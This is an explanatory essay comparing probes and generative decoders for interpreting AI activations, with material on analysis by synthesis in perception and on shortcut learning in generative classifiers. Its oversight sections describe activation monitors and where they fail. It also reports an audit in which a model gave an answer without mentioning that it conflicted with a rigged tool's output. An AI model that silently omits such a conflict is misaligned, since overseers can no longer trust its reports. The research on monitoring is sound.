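# Does understanding a model require a decoder that can regenerate its inputs?

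## Two ways to read a network's internal states

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what those steps do, and nobody writes down what the intermediate results mean. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Some of its methods use an internal state, meaning a set of these intermediate results, to answer one fixed question. Others use it to generate an image, a text, or a rebuilt copy of the state itself. An old intuition favours the methods that generate. It is related to "analysis by synthesis", the idea in the science of perception that recognising a thing involves producing a version of it internally. Whether the intuition is correct matters in practice now that AI companies use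 both kinds of method on their commercial language models.

### What there is to read

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, called an *activation*. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. Each activation is a vector $h$, usually with thousands of entries.

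Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running total, the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its result to the total and passes it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

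The attention module (Attn) mostly brings in information from other token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. If we unroll the equations, the activation at layer $\ell$ is the token's starting vector plus everything that every module has added so far, which is why a single activation from the middle of the network is worth reading. But Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the next layer also draws on the activations at earlier positions, so the model's output can depend on information that one activation doesn't contain.

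*Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) compares an activation to a variable in ordinary software. A programmer can inspect a variable, or add a check that halts the program if the variable takes a forbidden value. Nobody can do that with an activation, because its values don't show what it means or whether the computation is going well. Looking at an activation one entry at a time doesn't help much either, since a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts.

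An overseer, meaning a person or program responsible for catching a model's bad behaviour, has reason to examine the model's internal states as well as its *transcript*, the text that the model has read and written. Tests of behaviour cover a finite set of situations, and as Barez and colleagues note, they can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Different processes can also produce the same output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The transcript doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's output or had worked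 out 491 beforehand and disregarded the tool.

### Probes and decoders

A *probe* is a small model that predicts one chosen property from an activation. In symbols, it estimates $p(y \mid h)$, the probability of a property $y$ given the activation $h$. A researcher picks the property (say, whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack), collects activations with known answers, and fits a classifier to them. The simplest kind is linear:

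$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ converts the raw score into a probability. For any activation, the probe outputs only an answer to the chosen question. A probe that does well on new examples is evidence that the activation *encodes* the property, meaning it can be recovered from $h$. This doesn't show whether the model *uses* the property, meaning its later computation depends on it, and the same limitation applies to decoders.

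A *decoder* takes an activation, or a description of one, and generates what the activation encodes. An *input decoder* estimates $p(x \mid h)$, the probability of an entire input $x$ given the activation $h$, so nobody has to choose which property to decode. Wu and colleagues define the target as the set $S(h)$ of all inputs in the data that the network maps to exactly $h$, and count any member as a correct decoding. They could not list the set, so they trained a generative model to rebuild inputs from activations and treated its samples as approximate members.

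For a network that always computes the same $h$ from the same $x$, Bayes's rule gives the ideal decoder in one line. For any $x$ in $S(h)$,

$$p(x \mid h) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in S(h)} p(x')}$$

and for every other input the probability is zero. The set $S(h)$ is a fact about the network. The term $p(x)$, which measures how common each input is, is the decoder's *prior*: what it assumes about likely outputs before it sees the activation.

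On paper, an ideal input decoder makes probes redundant:

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid h)$$

With a decoder, we can answer a question about the input by generating many inputs from $h$ and counting how many have the property in question. A probe for one property can't be used this way to answer questions about others. But the term $p(y \mid x)$ in the formula requires somebody to be able to tell from a regenerated input whether the property holds. This is easy for "the picture is red" but hard for "the model gave this answer because of a hint in the prompt", since the prompt looks the same whether or not the hint had any effect.

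### Four shapes

For example, suppose a network receives one of four equally likely pictures, and its representation $h$ keeps only the shape. Let $h = +1$ for squares and $h = -1$ for circles.

| Input | $h$ | Shape probe | Colour probe | Decoder's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | square | coin toss | half red squares, half blue squares |
| Blue square | +1 | square | coin toss | half red squares, half blue squares |
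| Red circle | −1 | circle | coin toss | half red circles, half blue circles |
| Blue circle | −1 | circle | coin toss | half red circles, half blue circles |

The shape probe scores 100%, but the colour probe scores 50% because red and blue pictures of the same shape produce identical activations. For the activation of the red square, $S(h)$ contains the red square and the blue square, each with probability one half. Twenty samples from the decoder will therefore include roughly ten red squares, ten blue squares and no circles. The samples show that the activation preserves shape but not colour.

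We can learn the same thing about colour from the colour probe's 50% result, but only because someone thought to test for colour. That is easy with four pictures, but a real photograph or a long conversation has endless properties one might test for.

The demonstration depends on two details. First, the decoder has to produce several samples. If it printed only its best guess, it might show a red square, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes colour. Second, the even split comes from the prior. If nine in ten squares were red, an ideal decoder would return red squares nine times in ten, even from an activation that contains no information about colour.

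Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, did the same thing with photographs. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, to produce images from the 2,048 numbers that an image network uses to represent a photograph. They then generated images repeatedly from the same representation, and took features that stayed constant to be encoded in it and features that varied widely to be lost. Networks trained on unlabelled images retained details of background and object style, while a network trained with category labels seemed to discard them. When the generated images were fed back through the network, the closest match to their representations was nearly always the representation of the original photograph.

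### Regenerating the input and rebuilding the activation

*Input regeneration* means producing inputs that would give rise to a given activation. A decoder can also aim at the activation itself. *Activation reconstruction* means rebuilding $h$ from a compressed code or a text description, as a natural language autoencoder does with a passage of English in the middle. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one,

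$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the other. In the four-shapes case, the word "square" or "circle" is enough to rebuild $h$ exactly (an FVE of 1), but even the best possible input decoder identifies the right picture only half the time.

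Language models have the opposite problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions and with probability one, different prompts give a transformer different activations at the last token, so $S(h)$ has exactly one member. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts with the same activations. The paper's algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position. The last activation alone still determines the prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient method for finding it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between having a single correct answer and being able to compute it.

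By the strict standard of the four shapes, a language model's activation has lost nothing, and repeated sampling from an ideal decoder would return the same prompt every time. But the overseer already has the prompt, and can run the model on it again to rebuild the activation perfectly without learning anything more about what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among the ways their own method could fail, because a description that simply copied the input should also allow good reconstruction. They saw some copying, but their descriptions are shorter than many of the texts they trained on, which rules out copying everything.

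### Three claims about decoders

"Understanding a model requires a decoder" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

- *Necessity*: nobody understands what a model's internal states encode without a decoder that can regenerate from them. A single clear case of understanding reached by another route would refute this.
- *Sufficiency*: if an explanation allows successful regeneration, of the input or of the activation, then the explanation is true. A false explanation with a high reconstruction score would refute this.
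- *Oversight advantage*: decoders give overseers more than probes do. This is a comparison, so the answer may change with the task.

Every good explanation might have to pass the test of regeneration, while some bad ones pass it too. Regeneration would then be necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. The claim about oversight is also independent of the others, because a description with several false details can still help an auditor if it points to a problem that other methods can then confirm.

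### What would count as stronger oversight

The oversight claim needs a further choice, because "stronger" has several meanings and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

Understanding a model could mean finding problems that nobody asked about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated text descriptions of the model's activations, the descriptions pointed to a user whose first language was "really" Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. That led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A probe for whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker might have detected the same thing, but nobody had a reason to train one.

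Monitoring a model's activations could mean fewer false alarms. An overseer of a large service can't block or investigate many innocent conversations, so a monitor should be judged by the share of real problems it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, calibrated their monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Their probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text. An overall measure such as AUROC is a poor substitute for this kind of figure, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and a working alarm has to use one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922, which means that a randomly chosen problem case outscored a randomly chosen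 harmless one about 92% of the time. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 problem cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, so the exact result deserves some caution.

Probes also require much less extra computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway and only the probe has to be added. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Google has put misuse probes into its Gemini service. Alfano and colleagues' probe slowed the model's output by 0.6% and required one additional graphics processor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, by contrast, writes about 500 tokens per activation, and they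 consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Finally, stronger oversight could mean answering questions that can't be answered from the transcript. Denamganaï separates facts that can be established from the conversation, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance", from facts about the model's processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Establishing the second kind takes an experiment, such as running the model again without the hint to see whether the answer changes. An activation can't add information about the first kind, because the model computed the activation from that same text. So when a decoder correctly reports what a conversation is about, an overseer could have learned as much by reading the conversation.

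## Analysis by synthesis in the science of perception

The preference for generative methods is older than neural networks. In the nineteenth century, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that we see whatever objects would have to be in front of us to make the impression our nerves receive. On his account, perceiving means working backwards from effects to causes. In analysis by synthesis, a specific proposal for how to do this, the perceiver generates candidate causes, works out what each would look or sound like, and keeps the one that best fits the signal.

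### Origins in speech research

Speech engineers developed analysis by synthesis before psychologists adopted it. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues wanted to describe speech by the resonances of the vocal tract that produced it (*Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, 1961). Their analyser compared the spectrum of a recording (its energy at each frequency) with a series of spectra that it synthesised. Stevens and Halle's group at MIT ran the method on the TX-0, an early computer, to measure the main resonances of vowels.

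*Speech recognition* (Halle and Stevens, 1962) proposed analysis by synthesis as a way to recognise phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. The proposed recogniser generates patterns internally, following adaptable instructions, until one matches the input as well as possible. Halle describes a simpler account, which most linguists assumed at the time, in which the listener cuts the utterance into segments and looks each one up in a memorised list of what phonemes sound like. But a phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbours and the speaker. Rules for producing speech already cover much of this variation, so a listener who can apply them internally doesn't need an entry for every variant.

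Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) extended the idea from speech to perception in general. Neisser proposed that perception begins with a quick, rough analysis, after which the perceiver actively constructs whatever they attend to.

### The loop, step by step

Yuille and Kersten's 2006 article *Vision as Bayesian inference*, which updated the idea for computer vision, illustrates the loop with an image of letters and bars. Suppose one of the letters is an F.

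1. The system proposes causes. An edge detector finds straight segments, and grouping rules join those that line up or run parallel. The segments suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars.
2. It synthesises. From its model of each candidate, the system works out which features the image ought to contain.
3. It compares. An E should have a bottom stroke, which is missing. Parallel bars leave the upright unexplained. The F accounts for almost everything.
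4. It revises. The system keeps the F, drops the other two, and moves on to the parts of the image that it hasn't explained yet.

The first step makes the method feasible, because a large vocabulary of objects has too many possible combinations to synthesise each one and check it against the image. In *Models of Phonetic Recognition III*, Zue deals with the same problem in speech by first sorting the sounds into broad phonetic categories, which narrows down the candidate words.

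The Bayesian form of the theory says how to weigh the candidates:

$$p(\text{cause} \mid \text{signal}) \propto p(\text{signal} \mid \text{cause})\; p(\text{cause})$$

The first term on the right is the *likelihood*, or how probable this signal would be if the cause were present. It goes from causes to signals, so calculating it requires some knowledge of how the world produces images or sounds. The second term is the prior, which here measures how common the cause is. Together they make up a *generative model*.

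A test photograph in Yuille and Kersten's article shows why both terms matter. A fast face detector wrongly identified a patch of tree bark as a face. In an example with invented numbers, one face patch in ten would look like this patch, but only one bark patch in a thousand would, and only two patches in a thousand in this wood would contain a face.

| Cause | Likelihood | Prior | Product | Probability given the signal |
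|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 17% |
| Bark | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000998 | 83% |

A face fits the pattern a hundred times better than bark does, but bark is about five times more probable. If a fifth of the patches contained faces, there would be a 96% probability that the same pattern was a face. So a good match between the synthesised signal and the real one doesn't establish the cause.

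For a whole photograph, Yuille and Kersten describe a search that starts from some interpretation $W$ and repeatedly tries small changes, such as adding an object, deleting one, or splitting a region in two. The probability of moving to a new interpretation $W'$ is

$$K(W, W') = q(W, W')\; a(W, W')$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing the change and $a$ the probability of accepting it. Fast detectors supply the proposals and the generative model decides which to accept. In the long run, the search visits each interpretation in proportion to its probability given the image. On the photograph with the tree, the detectors proposed the face and the generative model rejected it.

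Yuille and Kersten add that Bayesian inference doesn't necessarily require analysis by synthesis. A system could arrive at the right probabilities without producing a candidate image and checking it.

### Predictive coding

A loop of proposals and checks is hard to test until someone says which parts of the brain do what. *Predictive coding*, in the form it took in the late 1990s, does so for vision. Each visual area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity, and the lower area sends back only the error. In the simplest version, activity $r$ in one area predicts the image $I$ as $Ur$, where $U$ holds learned features, and the activity then changes in the direction that shrinks the error:

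$$\Delta r = \eta\, U^{\top}(I - Ur)$$

For a single feature with $U = 2$, $I = 6$, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a starting activity $r$ of 1, the prediction is 2 and the error is 4, so $r$ rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The next error is 2.4, which raises $r$ to 2.28, and $r$ eventually settles at 3, where the error is zero. Fuller versions also pull $r$ towards the prediction from the next area up.

The theory offers an explanation for why some cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. In natural scenes, a short stretch of edge is usually part of a longer one, so a higher area can predict a long line well but an isolated short one badly. If these cells signal prediction errors, they should stop responding to the long line. Simulated networks trained on natural photographs behave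 this way, and cutting the feedback from the higher area removes most of the effect.

Evidence from human brains is suggestive. Yuille and Kersten cite a brain-imaging study in which activity in primary visual cortex fell and activity in a higher area rose as lines came together into a whole shape. *The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex* reports a more direct test with Mooney faces, which are stark black-and-white pictures that people can recognise as faces although the usual details of eyes and mouth are missing. The researchers expected a higher face area to send predictions about facial parts down to a lower one, the occipital face area. In 24 participants, the right occipital face area did respond later to Mooney faces than to ordinary ones. But a delay would also be expected if poor pictures take longer to process from the bottom up.

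### Networks that learn to invert a generator

The *Helmholtz machine*, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, avoids the slow search by using two networks that train each other. The generator produces signals from causes, and the recognition network infers causes directly from signals. When the machine receives real data, the recognition network estimates the causes and the generator learns to reproduce the data from them. When it receives none, the generator samples causes and produces signals from them, and the recognition network learns to recover those causes. After training, recognition takes one quick pass. Yuille and Kersten noted in 2006 that the approach had worked only on simple images.

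In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) scaled up the recognition network for faces and replaced the learned generator with a graphics program. The program picks a random three-dimensional face shape, skin texture, head pose and lighting direction, and renders a picture. The network learns to recover these settings from the picture. Once trained, it does this in a single pass, while a conventional search with the graphics program needs hundreds of iterations to do about as well.

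Yildirim and colleagues compared their network with recordings from macaques, whose brains contain a chain of areas specialised for faces. The monkeys had seen photographs of 25 people in seven poses each. Early in the chain, cells respond mainly to the pose. In the middle, they respond alike to poses that mirror each other, such as left and right profiles. At the end, they respond to the individual from any angle. The researchers measured how strongly each of these three patterns appeared at each of the three stages, and did the same for three layers of their network. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.96. For a network trained to identify people, the correlation was 0.36.

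The 0.96 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because three patterns at three stages make only nine pairs of numbers. But the identity network also failed in a way that doesn't depend on the correlation, since none of its layers resembled the middle stage. Yildirim and colleagues also tried autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and learn to rebuild the picture from it. These had a learned decoder but still didn't produce the full pattern that the monkeys showed. Training the network to output the shape and texture behind the picture seemed to be what mattered.

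The team also ran three experiments in which people judged whether two face pictures showed the same person. In the first, pose and lighting varied freely. In the second, the test picture was a grey sculpture without skin texture, and in the third it was a flat, distorted texture with little information about shape. People got 66%, 64% and 61% right. The inverse graphics network's similarity scores correlated with the share of people answering "same" at 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55. An identity network fine-tuned on faces from the same graphics program did about as well in the first experiment but significantly worse in the other two. Because the inverse graphics network keeps shape and texture apart, the researchers could fit the weight given to each. The weight on shape was 0.73 in the first experiment, 0.98 for the sculptures and 0.43 for the flat textures.

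The last test was the hollow-face illusion, in which a mask seen from the inside looks like an ordinary face lit from the wrong direction. When the researchers gradually flattened a face and then turned it inside out, people's judgements of the lighting direction and the network's estimates both swung round just as the depth became negative. Yildirim and colleagues concede that a plain network trained to estimate lighting might do the same, but their network's training included no hollow faces.

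### The feedforward objection

Recognition may be too fast for a feedback loop. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* People can classify a picture within 150 to 200 milliseconds. In some studies, they pick up its meaning after seeing it for as little as 13 milliseconds before a second image, called a mask, appears. The mask seems to block feedback from higher brain areas to lower ones. It makes recognition worse, but people still do far better than chance, which suggests that recognition relies mostly on a single *feedforward* pass from the eye upwards.

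The rival theory holds that vision is *discriminative*. A discriminative model maps the signal directly to the properties that matter, much as a probe maps an activation to a label, without representing how those properties produce the signal. Such networks recognise objects well, and their successive layers predict activity in successive areas of the visual cortex.

In defence of synthesis, Yuille and Kersten accept that some judgements are too quick for a verification loop, but argue that a strong enough proposal can be accepted before any checking starts. Their theory then uses synthesis for hard cases. Another reply is that the experiments on fast perception use clear, high-contrast pictures. With such pictures the likelihood outweighs the prior, feedback has little to add, and both theories predict a quick answer. A trained inverse network like Yildirim and colleagues' is also feedforward,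 so speed isn't evidence against it.

The first two replies seem sound, but they make the theory harder to refute. The third gives up the loop and keeps only the idea that vision recovers the causes of images.

Difficult pictures ought to be a better test. People take longer to recognise them, whereas a purely feedforward network takes the same number of steps for every picture. But as Peters and colleagues point out, signals might need the extra time to build up at each stage. The networks that best match people's accuracy and speed in recognising difficult pictures are discriminative, though many have *recurrent* connections, which let activity go round in loops.

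### What each side predicts

The paper by Peters and colleagues is unusual because its thirteen authors come in roughly equal numbers from the two camps. They agree that the brain estimates hidden properties $z$ from an observation $o$, but disagree about whether it does so by learning $p(z \mid o)$ directly or by using a model of $p(o, z)$, which describes how often properties and observations occur together. They set out how each side would explain each major finding.

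| Finding | Discriminative explanation | Generative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise flashed, masked pictures | One feedforward pass is enough | The pictures are clear, so the prior hardly matters |
| Some people have no mental imagery but see normally | Generating images is separate from seeing | Seeing needs a model of the world, but conscious imagery is a by-product |
| Knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it | Seeing doesn't consult a model of the world | The visual system has its own model, closed off from explicit knowledge |
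| People see the shape of an object under a cloth | Features learned for other tasks carry over | The brain models how cloth drapes and inverts the process |
| Higher visual areas send many connections back to lower ones | They carry attention or learning signals | They carry predictions or beliefs |

Every row has an entry in both columns, which roughly matches what Peters and colleagues conclude. Much of the usual evidence fits either theory. Part of the confusion comes from treating feedback as the defining feature of a generative model. A discriminative network can have feedback, and a feedforward network can invert a generative model, exactly in simple cases and approximately in others. A generative model may also only assign a probability to each pairing of cause and signal, without being able to produce a picture.

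They suspect that the brain does some of both, perhaps making a fast discriminative guess and then refining it with slower generative steps when the picture is poor or a mistake would be serious. One study they cite supports a mixture. A model that combined learned features with a physics-based generator matched people better on objects under cloth than either kind of model did alone.

To separate the theories experimentally, Peters and colleagues recommend studying ambiguous pictures, mental imagery and the brain's spontaneous activity, where any generation should be easiest to detect. They want fast recordings from at least two areas at once, because rival algorithms may reach the same state in different ways. They also suggest trying the proposed tests on artificial networks built on each principle, to see whether the tests can tell them apart. The stimuli should be ones for which the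 theories make different predictions. Egger, Siegel and colleagues, in *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations*, use extreme lighting for this reason, since all the proposals make similar predictions for typical images.

In *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test for faces, with 864 participants. They trained six networks with the same architecture. One learned to recover the settings of a graphics program, as in the work of Yildirim and colleagues. Two learned to identify people and two were autoencoders; in each pair, one network was trained on synthetic faces and the other on photographs. The sixth learned to classify objects in photographs. Participants arranged sets of face pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked, and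 the researchers checked how well each network predicted the order. Half of the sets contained random pairs. For the other half, the researchers searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed.

On synthetic faces in varied poses, the inverse graphics network led the autoencoder trained on the same faces by 0.07 in transformed correlation with random pairs and by 0.31 with the pairs chosen by the search. The inverse graphics network and the autoencoder trained on photographs did best on these faces, but on photorealistic faces the best were the network trained to identify people in photographs and the network trained on objects.

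Across all conditions, three networks tied for first place: inverse graphics, identity from photographs, and object classification. All six networks scored well below the ceiling set by disagreement between people. The result qualifies the 2020 findings, in which inverse graphics had beaten identity training. Guo and colleagues' comparison is also incomplete, because the inverse graphics network was trained only on synthetic faces. A version trained on natural images would be hard to build, since nobody has the true shape and lighting settings for millions of photographs, and it is unclear whether it would have won outright.

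### From perceivers to observers

If future experiments strongly supported synthesis, we would learn how a perceiver gets to know the world. Someone who studies a neural network wants to understand the perceiver, which is a different problem. Scientists could record from a brain that perceives by synthesis and still not understand it, and they might understand a purely feedforward network without generating anything.

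The analogy works better if the observer is the perceiver and the network is the world. The activation $h$ is then the signal, the input $x$ is its cause, and the perceiver has the same task as the ideal input decoder. A researcher can propose an input, run the network on it, compare the resulting activation with $h$, and try again. Analysis by synthesis therefore works as a method for finding inputs, but it doesn't help an overseer of a language model, who already has the input.

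The face research is also an example of observers trying to understand a perceiver. To find out what the early macaque face areas represent, Yildirim and colleagues measured which photographs produced similar activity there, and compared the result with the similarities in several candidate representations, including the raw pixels. Maps of surface orientation and colour, which are an intermediate stage of the graphics program, matched best. The researchers didn't need to regenerate faces from the monkeys' neural activity, the way other researchers do from brain scans, but the generative model helped them by suggesting what to look for.

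Peters and colleagues warn against inferring too much from such a model. Two graphics programs with quite different internal settings can produce identical pictures. A brain might likewise track variables that are not in the researcher's program, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the pictures alone.

A perceiver may also not need to keep its generator. On the most literal reading of Yildirim and colleagues' theory, the brain uses a generative model to supply training examples and their correct answers, then relies on the feedforward network to see. Peters and colleagues consider generation used only in training compatible with a mainly discriminative view of vision. Guo and colleagues discarded their autoencoders' decoders after training and compared only the encoders with people. Two of the three networks that tied for first place had learned from labelled photographs and never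 had a generator, which counts against even the weaker claim that a generator is necessary for learning but dispensable afterwards.

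## Whether classifiers that generate rely less on shortcuts

Even if a perceiver can learn without a generator, having one might make the perceiver harder to fool. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises a cow in a grassy field but misses one on a beach. Grass is a *shortcut*, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not always elsewhere. A system that has to account for the whole picture should be less likely to rely on the grass alone. If that holds for classifiers, it is some reason to expect decoders to mislead overseers less than probes do.

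### Two ways to classify

A discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$, directly. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, or how probable each input is within each class, and gets to the label through Bayes's rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The discriminative classifier only needs features that separate cows from everything else, while the generative one also has to assign a probability to the rest of the image, including the sand and the sky.

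In 2001, most researchers thought it was a mistake to model the inputs of each class in order to classify them. Ng and Jordan (2001) tested that view in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, using two simple methods that both draw a straight boundary between two classes. Naive Bayes, the generative method, counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the frequencies as if the features were independent. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, adjusts all its weights together to separate the classes.

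With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it finds the best straight boundary and naive Bayes may settle on a worse one. But it can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features $n$, whereas naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with only about $\log n$. Naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately, and the chance that any one estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. To get all of them within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

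$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies $n$ by a thousand but only doubles $\log n$. For the error to settle this quickly, the features also have to carry enough information about the class.

So the generative method should be more accurate on small datasets and less accurate on large ones. Ng and Jordan found roughly this pattern on 15 datasets, although logistic regression never became as accurate on a few, mostly small ones. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) reports that Xue and Titterington challenged these findings in 2008. The theory also assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so it doesn't cover cases where a shortcut stops working.

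### Using an image generator as a classifier

Poor models of $p(x \mid y)$ long limited generative classifiers, but diffusion models model this distribution much better. Suppose a picture has the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock. Jaini and colleagues classify it as follows.

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each class, give the model the noisy picture with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", and have it predict the clean picture.
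3. Measure the squared distance between each prediction and the original.
4. Repeat with fresh noise of varying strength, and choose the class with the smallest average error.

In symbols,

$$\hat{y} \approx \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[\, w_t\, \|x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\|^2 \,\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\varepsilon$ at strength $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the prediction, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. The error stands in for $-\log p(x \mid y)$, which a diffusion model can't calculate exactly. "Dog" wins if the word helps the model restore the picture more than "clock" does.

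Classifying an image with a diffusion model takes far more computation than using an ordinary classifier, which processes the image once. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes a set-up with 250 evaluations per class for every image, or 250,000 for a thousand classes. Text requires less computation, because a language model can compute $p(x \mid y)$ exactly by processing the text once per class with a marker for that class at the start.

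### Tests with misleading features

The best evidence for the premise comes from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts. They compared generative classifiers with four discriminative methods, three of them designed to counter shortcuts or imbalanced data. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hard cases, which are the worst-scoring subgroup, data from a new source, or both.

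| Dataset and task | What can mislead | Standard discriminative | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender (few blond men) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon: tissue slides | Hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW: satellite images | Region and year | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

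The generative classifier came first on all five, though by only half a point on CelebA. It also beat standard training on ordinary test data for three of the datasets, but on CivilComments it scored 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training. The image generators were much larger than the discriminative networks, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since making the discriminative networks larger didn't close the gap.

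One comparison used the same architecture throughout. A language model trained to predict the label from the comment scored 35.7% on the worst subgroup of CivilComments. Training it to generate the comments as well made little difference (35.4%). The score rose to 61.4% when the model classified each comment by choosing the label that made the comment more probable. Learning to generate comments therefore helped only when the model used those probabilities to choose the label.

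Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the models keep learning. Once a shortcut gives the right answer on most training examples, a discriminative classifier has little left to learn from them, whereas a generative one still has the rest of the input to model. They also studied a toy problem with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A core feature equals $y$ plus random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shortcut agrees with $y$ 90% of the time, and the other features are noise. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, treats each class as a cloud of points around an average $\mu$ with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and weights the features by

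$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

With independent features, each weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. If the shortcut takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. The core feature's weight is $2/\sigma^2$, or about 89 when $\sigma = 0.15$, so the shortcut hardly matters. But when $\sigma = 0.6$, the core weight is only 5.6, and even with unlimited data the generative method would misclassify about 37% of the cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. Li and colleagues found that it did worse than logistic regression at this setting. The generative method relies most on whichever feature is most consistent, which need not be the right one.

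A newer test went against the premise that classifiers that generate rely less on shortcuts. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a diffusion classifier with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches pictures to captions and uses the same text encoder. When the pictures had backgrounds with conflicting textures, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4% for the diffusion classifier and from 97.5% to 90.1% for OpenCLIP. Both models also had to reject captions that got one object in a scene wrong. The diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time when that object was the largest and the correct caption named it first. When the object was a smaller one and the largest came last, the diffusion classifier was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP.

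The background misleads the classifier because the scoring rule makes it account for everything in the picture. The rule adds up the error over the whole picture, so large regions count for more whatever they show. The classifier did have one advantage over OpenCLIP, which more often gave one object's attributes to another. Shown two fruits and asked about the colour of one, the classifier chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP.

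The two papers may disagree because Li and colleagues trained their generators on the task itself, including some examples where the shortcut failed. Fathi and colleagues used a general-purpose image generator that could not have learned how unreliable backgrounds are for this task.

### Comparisons with human judgement

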